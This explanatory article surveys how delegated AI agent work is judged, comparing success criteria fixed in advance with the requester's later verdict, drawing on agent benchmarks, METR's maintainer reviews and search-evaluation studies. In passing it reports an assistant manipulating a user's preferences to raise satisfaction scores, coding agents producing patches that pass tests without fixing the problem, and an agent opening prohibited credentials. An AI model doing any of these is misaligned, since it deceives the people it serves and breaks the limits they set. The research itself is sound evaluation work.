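# Judging delegated work: the requester's later verdict compared with a specification fixed in advance

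## What does it mean to judge a delegated task before or after it is done?

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that writes text and also takes actions, such as opening web pages, editing files, sending email and paying for things. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals.

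*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, so that an AI agent acts on a person's behalf. The requester is the person who hands over the task and for whom the result is meant. The agent also gets a good deal of discretion, since it has to interpret the instruction, choose the steps and decide what to report at the end. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, in which delegation done well also involves responsibility, accountability, clear boundaries and clarity of intent. The instructions people type tend to leave their intent unclear.

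There are two ways to judge whether an agent has done a delegated task. One is to write down what counts as success before the agent starts. This prior specification may be a plain statement, a test that software can run, or a list of success criteria, all of which an acceptable result must satisfy. The other is to show the requester the finished work and ask whether it is acceptable. The requester's answer is a later verdict. The two methods can give different results for the same piece of work, and someone then has to decide which result to accept.

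Developers make that choice every time they evaluate an agent, because they score it against a recorded answer, and they often train on such answers too. The recorded answer is a label, and the label that an evaluation treats as correct is its ground truth. In remote sensing, ground truth meant data gathered at the earth's surface to calibrate measurements made from above. The ISO/IEC standard for AI terminology (2022) defines it only as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that the term does not imply that the labels consistently match the real world. Unlike the depth of a lake, which exists whether or not anyone measures it, the correctness of delegated work depends on what a person wanted, and that can change from one day to the next.

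### A request with gaps in it

Suppose a manager, Ruth, messages an agent: "book a two-day offsite for my team of eight, under $6,000." An offsite is a work meeting away from the office, usually for both planning and recreation. The message sets three conditions that anyone could check. It leaves out the dates, the place, whether people stay overnight, whether the $6,000 has to cover train fares, and what the two days are for. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something on which success depends.

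*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, sorts such gaps by the kind of information affected (the goal, the context or a constraint) and by whether that information is ambiguous or missing. In Ruth's message the goal is ambiguous, since an offsite could be a working session or a thank-you. The dates and the team's home towns are missing context, and the budget is an ambiguous constraint. *AM-Bench* can still score an agent on an incomplete request because each request has a full specification of the intended task, which is used as the reference.

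Ruth's message leaves out some details she has already decided and others she may not have decided yet. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions are typically partial, belonging to larger plans whose details people fill in as the need arises. If asked, Ruth could say whether the budget includes train fares, but she might not know yet what sort of place she wants.

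Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, call a task ill-defined when its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are so underspecified, ambiguous or subjective that no fixed objective standard can determine success and judging it requires interpretation.

### The request, the delivery and the aftermath

Ruth sends her message at t0, sees the booking at t1, and knows how it all turned out at t2 (a week after the team gets back, say). Each moment sets a different target for the agent.

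The target at t0 is what Ruth meant, including anything she didn't type but would have said straight away if the agent had asked. The target at t1 is what she wants once she has an actual venue in front of her. The target at t2 is what served her and her team.

The three targets roughly match items on Gabriel's list of things an AI system might align with, which includes instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests. What Ruth meant is an intention, as opposed to a literal instruction like the one that ruined King Midas. Her acceptance or rejection at t1 is a choice, so it reveals a preference. What served her by t2 is closest to an interest, or to the preference she would have had with full information. The match is only rough because Gabriel's list is not a timeline and Ruth also has interests at t0, although nobody can check at that point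 how a particular booking served them.

The same work can easily succeed by one target and fail by another. Suppose that at t0 Ruth wants a quiet place booked for her team's planning. At t1 the place looks dreary and she wishes it were a hotel in the city. By t2 the team has finished its plan a day early because there was nothing else to do there. The booking is a success by her aim at t0, a failure by her wish at t1, and a success by the result at t2.

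Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this mathematically. Standard models of a decision-making agent use a single reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Carroll and colleagues add a subscript θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same step can then be worth a lot under R_θ and very little under R_θ′. They call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy (rule for choosing actions) is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

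Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant can't follow both instructions. Always following the earlier one doesn't work well, and neither does always following the later one. If developers always score the assistant by what a person wanted at the start, they can lock the person into those initial preferences. If they score it by later satisfaction, they reward it for making the person easier to satisfy, for instance by soothing Alice's worries about her health until she stops minding. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward function is normative, and that the formal structure of a case may not settle it.

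Waiting until t2 still leaves a choice, because someone has to decide when t2 is. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects to judging outcomes only by the preferences people express during an interaction, because this privileges earlier or momentary states of mind. It proposes using reflective endorsement, meaning how far a person still supports what happened when looking back from a final time T. The result depends on T, as the paper acknowledges. Ruth could be happy with the offsite in October but regret it in March, when the plan her team made there fails.

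The point of delivery is also imprecise, because a requester can judge the work before or after checking what was done. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate websites, using a language model to play the requester. On tasks that change something on a site, this simulated requester rates the work at delivery and again after seeing what actually changed. Ruth has the same two chances to judge. She can read a cheerful message announcing that her offsite is booked, or she can open the booking and read the cancellation terms. Both judgments happen at t1, but they may differ.

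### When the standard is set, and who applies it

When to set the standard and who judges the work by it are separate choices, though people tend to conflate them when they talk of judging "before" or "after". Either the requester or an outside rater, meaning a person or model that judges the work without having made the request, can apply a standard set before or after the work is done.

Ruth could write a checklist at t0 and check the booking against it herself at t1, in which case the standard is set early and the requester applies it. She could instead skip the checklist and react to the booking, which is a later verdict in the ordinary sense. She could also give her checklist to a colleague in finance, who has no stake in the offsite, to apply for her. Or the colleague could look at the booking without a checklist and say whether it looks like a decent offsite.

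Evaluations often combine a standard fixed in advance with an outside rater. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their principle in *EverydayBench* as "fix the standard of completion, not the solution". For a request to find a bag under $75 for full-day backpacking, the criteria are set before any agent runs, and many different bags can meet them. A language model scores the work against the rubric, using the results of software checks. Huang and colleagues say they assess observable properties of the work and leave out a user's subjective satisfaction and unexpressed preferences. They do include some things a user would reasonably expect without asking, such as advice about cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. A prior specification can therefore cover more than the literal request, at least where most people share the expectation, but it has more trouble with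 expectations particular to Ruth.

Both the requester and a third party can also judge the same finished work. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), language models playing users report their own satisfaction with a conversation, and third-party annotators rate satisfaction too.

If a test written before the run passes the offsite and Ruth then rejects it, the two labels differ in both timing and judge, and either could explain the disagreement. Ruth may see something at t1 that nobody could have seen at t0, or she may always have cared about things that the author of the test did not. To find out which, an evaluator would have to change one and hold the other fixed.

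Even an outside rater who knows all of Ruth's requirements might not judge as she does. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, distinguish a user's requirements from the user's judgment criteria and hold that a faithful simulated requester has to reproduce both. Two managers could want the same offsite and still disagree about whether a venue with seven good bedrooms and one tiny one is acceptable.

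A checker can also fail work that the requester would welcome. Li and colleagues describe an agent that drafts an offer to a freelancer and then stops. A checker that requires a sent offer fails this work, but a cautious requester who had asked to approve things first would be delighted.

### One rejection, four explanations

In Ruth's case, the agent books a lodge in the hills, fifty minutes' drive from the office. The booking is for Tuesday and Wednesday and includes eight single rooms for Tuesday night, a meeting room and all meals, for $5,480 with tax. It meets every condition in her message. Ruth opens the confirmation and writes back, "This is wrong. It's too far out."

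Ruth may have needed somewhere closer all along. Two people on her team have babies and must be able to get home each night, at short notice if necessary. Ruth knew this at t0 and would have said so if asked, but she left it out because it seemed obvious to her. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover on a ticket that may be nonrefundable. This can happen even if the agent has no wayward goals of its own, because the traveller never ruled out the layover.

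Ruth may instead have had no view about distance when she wrote the request. If the agent had asked, she would have said "anywhere nice". She began to want her team in a town only after she saw the photographs, which showed pine trees, one road in and no restaurant. This is a constructed preference, one that a person forms while choosing or judging. No checklist written at t0 could have included it, because she had not formed it yet.

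Ruth may also misremember her own request. She is sure that she wrote "near the office", but she wrote that last year about a different offsite, and this year she would have been fine with the hills. Memory errors like this can be simple confusion, or they can come from hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know a result to overstate how foreseeable it was or how firmly they had expected it.

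The verdict can also be mistaken. Fifty minutes would suit Ruth, but she typed the lodge's name into a map, got another lodge with the same name, and read "3 hr 10 min".

| Explanation | Did the lodge fit what Ruth meant at t0? | Does it fit what she wants at t1? | What might have prevented the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement held but unstated | No | No | A question from the agent before booking |
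| Preference formed on seeing the venue | Yes | No | A look at some venues before paying |
| Misremembered request | Yes | Unclear until she rereads her message | Her original message, next to the booking |
| Mistaken verdict | Yes | Yes | The right map |

The table does not cover t2 because we can't tell from any of the four explanations how two days at the lodge would have gone, and nobody will find out if Ruth cancels.

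A "no" in the table also doesn't prove that the agent did badly. We could reasonably expect an agent to wonder whether everyone can stay overnight, but not to know about the babies.

A single accept/reject label doesn't show which of these four situations led to a rejection, and collecting more labels does not help. Suppose Ruth's company looks at 100 bookings that met every written condition and finds that requesters rejected 20 of them. Let u, f, m and e be the numbers of rejections due to unstated requirements, freshly formed preferences, misremembered requests and erroneous verdicts, with one cause for each rejection. Then u + f + m + e = 20, which is one equation with four unknowns. Unstated requirements could account for all 20 rejections or none of them. Ten thousand more bookings would give a more precise rejection rate, but they still wouldn't show how many rejections each cause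 accounts for.

Gabriel raises a more general version of this problem, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named degeneracy. Any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Zhou and Shbita similarly complain that when a benchmark metric combines several dimensions into one number, a low score gives a developer little idea of what went wrong or what to fix.

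Asking Ruth for her reason will sometimes work, but here she answers "too far out", which she would say in all four cases. The unstated requirement and the misremembered request are especially hard to tell apart by interview, because in both Ruth sincerely reports that she wanted somewhere close from the start. The explanations can also mix. She might dislike the lodge because of the photographs, and within a day or two misremember having asked for a town.

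A developer who trains an agent only on whether Ruth accepted or rejected its work penalises it equally for never asking about overnight stays and for finding a lodge she would have loved but rejected because she looked up a different one by mistake. Acceptances are no easier to interpret, since Ruth might reply "great, thanks!" to that same lodge after looking only at the price.

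## How is the intended outcome fixed in advance, and where do later human verdicts depart from it?

A requester's bare yes or no is hard to interpret and takes far longer to get than a script's result. Most people who evaluate agents therefore decide what counts as success before the agent runs. Some store one right answer. Others list conditions that many different results could meet, and then need a person or model to judge whether a given result meets them.

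### Answers, end states, tests and criteria

A reference answer is the strictest kind of prior specification. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) describes GAIA, a set of 466 questions that require browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning. A script compares the agent's short answer with a stored one. This works for a question like "what year did this museum open?" but not for Ruth's offsite, because the evaluator would have to pick one venue and fail all the others, including some that Ruth would like better. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to stored answers, and add that on the live web a right answer can become wrong when a price changes.

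An end-state check tests what the agent has changed. WorkBench, which Koc and colleagues also describe, has 690 workplace requests and compares five databases with their expected state afterwards. For Ruth, a script could open the booking system, count the rooms and add up the charges. It wouldn't check how the agent made the booking, which is usually an advantage, but sometimes the method matters. In one *AM-Bench* task, the agent sets permissions on a directory, and the evaluator fails it for opening a prohibited source of credentials, even if the final permissions are correct.

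In software, the specification fixed in advance is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the agent's code and check whether it does what it should. SWE-bench is a benchmark of problems people reported to open-source projects. OpenAI used to rely on it heavily and describes how it works in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each problem has tests that fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, as well as regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and catch accidental damage. The agent gets the problem report and the code but never sees the tests.

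Tests are attractive because they give the same verdict every time. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which evaluates coding agents inside a networked game engine, graded all 1,210 submissions a second time, and every verdict matched the first. It also traced 1,032 of its 1,114 tests to requirements in the task descriptions, and checked whether the tests caught errors deliberately introduced into copies of the correct solutions.

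Criteria allow much more variety. Koc and colleagues wrote 721 of them for 90 everyday tasks, each a short statement that is true or false of the agent's work. A language model judges the statements one at a time, and a run passes only if all of them hold. In one task, a host wants a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and asks the agent to name the files that settled the budget and the timing. Of 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the files that the criteria required, which gave them the same grade as a recommendation for a closed restaurant.

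The host did ask for the file names, so this criterion is faithful to the request. Koc and colleagues can't tell whether a real host would have sent back a correct recommendation for failing it, because they collected human judgments on single criteria and not on whole submissions. On those criteria, their model judge's verdicts matched human judgments in 250 of 278 cases. People upheld 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, and when every criterion has to hold, one wrong fail can cause an otherwise perfect run to fail.

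### How EverydayBench reaches a verdict

Huang and colleagues' *EverydayBench*, from November 2026, shows in more detail what it takes to specify success for work that has no single right answer. Its 77 tasks cover eight areas of life and work and have an average of 7.6 success criteria each. At least three curators work on each task and must agree at every step.

Take their studio-rental task, in which the agent searches public listings and recommends one to three flats. The curators first write down the criteria, both stated and implied, and then decide how to check each one:

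- A direct test handles anything that a script can settle from the submission alone. In the rental task, it recomputes the monthly cost and the cash needed to move in, and compares them with the caps.
- A source-grounded check compares a factual claim, such as the quoted rent, with the live web page that the agent cites for it.
- A rubric covers what is left, such as whether the recommendation weighs the trade-offs in a way the person could use.

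Next, the curators group the criteria into components of the finished work and describe what a score of 1, 3 or 5 looks like for each component. The judging model, GPT-5.4, scores every component. A task passes if the weighted average of its component scores is at least 85% and no component scores below 3.

A failed test or source check doesn't fail the task by itself. It only informs the model's scoring, since a cited page that won't load may matter very little to the overall result. This is probably closer than ShellBench's rule to how a person would judge the failure, but a language model then makes the final judgment on conditions that a script could have enforced.

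The pass rate depends heavily on the cutoff. Across the 19 main configurations (pairings of a model with agent software), 31.72% of runs pass at the 85% cutoff Huang and colleagues chose. At 75%, 53.86% would pass, and at 95%, only 7.38%. The ranking of the configurations barely changes between 75% and 90%, so the benchmark is much better for ranking agents than for measuring how often they succeed. Ruth also applies a cutoff when she says yes or no, though she has never had to write it down.

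To validate the judge, Huang and colleagues had two people score 72 components from 16 tasks, using the same instructions, descriptions and findings as the model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the model and a person averaged 0.628, and agreement between the two people was 0.642. On whether a web page supports a claim, the model was somewhat further behind, at 0.709 against 0.810. The model therefore applies the rubric about as consistently as people do. But both people were outside raters working from the curators' descriptions, and neither was looking for a flat, so their agreement with the model is no evidence about whether someone who needed the flat would have accepted the result. *EverydayBench* deliberately excludes subjective satisfaction, and this check doesn't measure it either.

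Agents often lose points for missing needs that a request leaves unstated. Even the four high-scoring configurations that Huang and colleagues examined lost points for this in 16.5% of components. In one task, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent to short-stay guests, and asks for a quick check of the market. The curators expected the agent to find out whether the area allows such rentals, because if it doesn't, the state of the market is irrelevant. GPT-6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, wrote only that the property must be legally eligible. A buyer would almost certainly want to know whether the rentals are allowed, but the criterion is still the curators' forecast of what a requester would say later.

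The *EverydayBench* specification was also not fixed entirely in advance. The curators looked at good and bad results from pilot runs and revised the criteria until valid alternatives passed and known failures lost points. They thus used their later verdicts on the pilot work to write the standard for the runs that counted. The *GameEngineBench* team also revised its tests and instructions after inspecting failures from preliminary runs of the same eleven configurations that it went on to grade. I would not call this cheating, since an untried rubric is likely to be worse.

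But the standard was fixed only before the runs that counted, not before the pilot runs, so it may suit the kinds of result that the pilot agents happened to produce.

Fixed criteria don't guarantee a fixed label either. Huang and colleagues rescored one set of finished work against the live web. The mean score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Prices and availability had changed in that time, though the work and the criteria were the same.

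### Deleting part of the request and keeping the answer

People's real requests are often much shorter than benchmark tasks. To study short requests with a fixed standard for scoring, researchers can delete part of the request from a complete task and still score against the complete version.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automate this. A language model splits the full request into pieces of information and gives each piece two scores, either 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is whether the task would fail without the piece, and guessability is whether an agent could work it out from context. The priority for deletion is

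priority = criticality × (1 − guessability),

so a vital detail that nobody could guess scores 1, and a vital but obvious one scores 0. The pipeline deletes one or two pieces, and agents then attempt the shortened task several times. If no attempt succeeds, Pu and colleagues call the gap outcome-critical. If some succeed and the end states differ, the gap is divergent. If every attempt reaches the same successful end state, it is benign.

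The released set contains 285 tasks shortened by deleting text. On 100 of these, which require the agent to use outside tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three tries on 47% of the shortened versions and 100% of the full versions. When it could ask questions of a simulated requester who had the deleted text, it succeeded on 78% of the shortened versions.

The full version of a request may not be what a real person who typed the short version would want. Pu and colleagues noticed one way this can happen. Cutting "find me all users between the age of 18 and 34" down to "find me all users" leaves a valid request for something else. They therefore look for cases where every attempt fails but all of them end in the same state, and have a language model check whether the agents have correctly done a new task. Of 233 candidates from one source benchmark, they classed 18 as new tasks.

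This filter works only when the agents agree. Pu and colleagues give "list top customers" as an example of a vague request. Suppose the deleted words were "by profit margin", and some agents rank customers by revenue and others by number of orders. Every attempt fails and the end states differ, so the gap is outcome-critical by the definitions above. But someone who really typed only "list top customers" might have been happy with either list.

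No real person typed the shortened request. People leave out a detail because it seems obvious, or because they don't know it or don't care about it. The deletion formula favours details that matter a lot and that nobody could guess, which may not be what people tend to leave out. It also builds in one of the four explanations for Ruth's rejection, that she had a requirement but didn't state it. The simulated requester always has the missing detail ready and never replies that it hadn't considered the question. *LHAW* is a good test of whether agents notice a gap and ask about it, but its failure rates don't estimate how often people who send short requests would reject the work.

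*AM-Bench* has the same design and the same difficulty. Its 48 tasks each have a full version and six incomplete ones, and the evaluators ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. To succeed, an agent must complete the intended task and comply with the intended constraints, including any omitted from the request. When the constraints were unclear, the agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full information, but their compliance rate was 73.0 points lower.

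Much of that fall comes from agents breaking rules they had not been told clearly, or at all. In a scheduling task, for example, one version of the request omits a ban on access to certain material, but the evaluator still fails an agent that opens it. The full request is probably a fair guide to what a requester would want in this case, because hardly anyone wants an agent opening restricted files, and an employer may have a rule against it.

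A reference fixed in advance is more doubtful when the request leaves out the goal. One task originally asks for an exact count of the lines in a file. A shortened version identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce, yet the line count remains the reference. It isn't obvious that someone who sent the shortened request would want a line count. Asking is sensible, and some agents did, but nobody answered them, so the evaluator recorded the task as incomplete. Such cases contribute to the 57.2-point drop in completion when goals were unclear. The *AM-Bench* paper acknowledges that waiting for an answer can be appropriate, and separately estimates how much the questions might have helped.

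### What maintainers made of code that passed the tests

None of these benchmarks includes a verdict from anyone with a stake in the finished work. The best evidence of such verdicts comes from open-source software. Someone reports a problem (an issue), someone proposes a code change (a patch, submitted as a pull request), and a maintainer, who looks after the project, either merges the change or asks for improvements.

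METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, made a first comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 issues from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the original human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had got the core function wrong. The staff estimated that fixing such a patch would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours that people had taken to do the original tasks. Four patches is a tiny sample, and the reviewers were neither maintainers of the projects nor blind to who had written the code.

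METR (2026) corrected both of these faults in a larger study, published in March. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that engineers had checked by hand. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would in their ordinary work, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

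METR's blinding matters because reviewers treat AI code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of how willing reviewers would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated an AI-written change lower than a human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. The blinding wasn't perfect, since AI code has a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember an old human patch.

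On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though every one had passed the tests and its own project had previously merged it. METR treats this 68% as the best anyone could expect and divides the maintainers' acceptance rates by it, which reduces the gap to its headline figure of 24.2 points.

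The two gaps determine both average pass rates. Let a be the average pass rate by the tests and m the average by the maintainers, in percent. Then a − m = 34.9 and a − m/0.68 = 24.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so m is about 23 and a is about 58.

| | Passed by the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 |
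| Relative to the human patches | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 |

The right gap to use depends on why the maintainers turned down a third of the human patches. If they were being erratic, the adjustment is fair. If the projects' standards have risen since, those rejections are correct by today's standards, and the larger gap better describes what a maintainer would say now. The 68% baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from 47 patches and so has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Applying the same adjustment across that range gives a gap of about 16 to 30 points, and METR's own error margins don't include this uncertainty.

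Either way, a later verdict from a qualified person is much less repeatable than a test. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready, and they put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. Many of the patches they rejected were evidently close to ready. When METR counted any test-passing patch rated at least 80% of the way there as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8.

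The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without solving the problem.

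A project's conventions mostly exist before the agent starts, so a rejection for ignoring them usually concerns a requirement that somebody already had but didn't put in the tests. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem shows that the tests were incomplete even as a check on that fix. Both kinds of rejection can happen without the maintainer forming a new preference on seeing the patch. METR's categories can't rule out new preferences, though, since "poor quality" could easily include a dislike that the maintainer didn't have beforehand.

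These verdicts came from maintainers, who have authority over the code and have to live with whatever they merge. They didn't necessarily make the request, so their verdicts aren't requesters' verdicts in the sense used here. The person who reported the issue may have been a user who just wanted a crash to stop and would have been happy with an ugly patch that stopped it. METR's gap is therefore between test results and maintainers' verdicts, and the gap between test results and requesters' verdicts could be smaller or larger.

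It is also unclear how far the result generalises, because METR studied part of one benchmark with one kind of agent software. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the effect of the project can't be separated from that of the maintainer. The issues were old, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. But METR also told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them not to penalise a patch for lacking tests of its own, which favoured the agents.

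The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and newer models may well do better on the things maintainers complained about. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but regards this as weak evidence because it depends on which models are in the sample.

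### Tests that fail good work and pass bad work

METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, and for its main result METR assumed that they would have rejected all those that failed. It also had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this made little difference to the gap. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and even in a random sample, one issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

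OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of one particular solution. One problem asks for a diagram tool to recognise type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution fails unless it uses that name. In another 18.8% the tests were too wide. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three, and models often repaired the described fault but failed on the other two.

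The two findings are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and these probably have more bad tests than most. It also counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues whose tests had actually rejected one.

Bad tests might explain a good part of METR's gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI's figure comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A deliberately generous estimate assumes that every agent failed all of these only because of the flaws, and that maintainers would have accepted the patches as readily as they accepted the old human ones. If the three projects also have their proportional share of flawed problems, the adjusted acceptance rate would rise by 16.4 points, and the gap would shrink from 24.2 points to about 8.

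OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers judged that for 9.4% of the tasks the main fault was that the tests were too lenient and could pass an incomplete solution. An automated review put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to the way they were written. A developer writes tests for a pull request to check that one change, not to define success for everyone who might attempt the problem. These tests were written before the agent began its work, but not before the first solution.

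Repairing the tests catches only some of the incorrect patches that pass them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identifies 484 such patches in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. The researchers turned examples of wrong behaviour into new tests, which caught 264 of the 484. They could add no tests for 81 tasks, most often because the original human patch was the only correct one that passed, so they had no second correct patch to confirm that a new test was fair.

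A maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that the code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines patches that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 patches that maintainers merged, 18 sped up the software when the researchers measured it, and nine produced no significant gain or slowed it down. Tests came with 28 of the merged patches, but for 17 of those, the tests also passed on the unpatched code.

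## Does it matter that the judge is the person who made the request?

METR's comparison of maintainers with test suites varied both the timing of the judgment and the judge. To find out what the requester adds, researchers have to let everyone judge finished work and vary only whether the judge is the person who asked for it. Search engine evaluators have made this comparison the longest. A search is a small delegated task in which someone types a few words and a machine does the work. Those words rarely cover everything the person wants.

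### Gold, silver and bronze judges

Developers usually test a search engine on a fixed set of queries, for which paid assessors have marked documents as relevant or irrelevant. Most assessors have no connection with the queries. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) divided judges into three classes. Gold judges wrote the request and are experts in that kind of task, silver judges are experts who didn't write it, and bronze judges are neither. For the offsite, Ruth is a gold judge if she has organised a few before. A manager at another firm who books two a year is silver, and a stranger who has only her message is bronze.

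Bailey and colleagues found little agreement between the three classes of judge about which documents were relevant. The scores and rankings of search systems also shifted with the class of judge, by small but consistent amounts. It was evidently a close call whether these shifts were big enough to matter, because the conclusions differ between two versions of the paper's abstract. According to the version on Microsoft's site, bronze judges may not be able to substitute for the other two classes. According to the version that NIST, the US standards agency, lists under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they may be able to, with some caution. Gold judges are preferred in both versions.

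### People judging their own searches

A gold judge differs from a bronze one in expertise as well as in having made the request. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, came closer to isolating the effect of having made the request. They asked a large pool of paid assessors to each contribute a query from their own Google histories that they had typed for personal reasons. Over 19 weeks, they collected 23,530 queries with known owners.

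In each of six experiments, assessors saw two lists of ten results side by side and picked the one they would prefer if they had issued the query. The person who issued each query and five others from the same pool judged its results, so the same people judged both their own queries and other people's. The screen did not show which queries were theirs.

In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease built one list to be better than the other, reasoning that Google's own ordering is on average better than a scrambled one. They scored a choice of the better list as +1, no preference as 0 and a choice of the worse list as −1. Owners averaged higher than outsiders in all five, by between 0.003 and 0.049, and the gap was statistically significant in three. A gap of 0.049 is equivalent to about five people in every hundred moving from "no preference" to the better list.

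That sounds negligible, but small gaps matter when the thing being measured is also small. The number of judgments needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to 1/m², where m is the average score. If outsiders average 0.05 and owners 0.09, outsiders need 1/0.05² = 400 units of judging, and owners need 1/0.09², or about 123. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.34, the figures are about 11 and 9, and hardly anyone would go to the trouble of finding owners. Chouldechova and Mease calculated the minimum number of judgments for each of their five comparisons:

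| Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's results 1 and 12–20 | Results 1 and 42–50 | 19 | 24 |
| Top ten | Top ten with two higher results and two lower ones swapped | 191 | 322 |
| Top ten | Results 11 and 12 inserted near the top | 60 | 60 |
| Results 1 and 12–20 | Result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Top ten | Top ten for the query with its third word deleted | 24 | 43 |

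Owners helped most in the last comparison, which resembles the deleted-text benchmarks for agents. One query was "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", and the worse list came from searching without "Mastercard". The owner is most likely to know whether the missing word mattered.

Owners had already seen Google's results for their own queries, so some may have picked the list that looked familiar. To avoid this, Chouldechova and Mease used two lists in the first comparison that were equally unlike the original page, and owners still did significantly better. The third comparison is also evidence against familiarity as the main explanation, since one list was the familiar top ten and owners had no significant advantage.

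The sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Outsiders disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral, as were the live-traffic measurements. This is the paper's most interesting result, but also the hardest to assess, because Google didn't let the researchers describe the change or publish the traffic data.

The study may understate the value of owners. Some owners judged a search weeks or months after they had stopped caring about it. They had also chosen queries that they didn't mind strangers seeing, which are probably easier for strangers to understand. On the other hand, between 45% and 61% of the queries dropped out of each experiment, mostly because people didn't complete the judgments, and nobody knows how the missing owners would have judged.

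Outsiders judge relevance better when the requester explains more. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (*A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, 2016) asked 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, to describe two real searches each, one closed, with a single clear answer, and one open. The descriptions averaged 86 words and included the purpose of the search and what would make a document relevant. For 16 of these searches, the requester and five other participants judged the same 15 documents.

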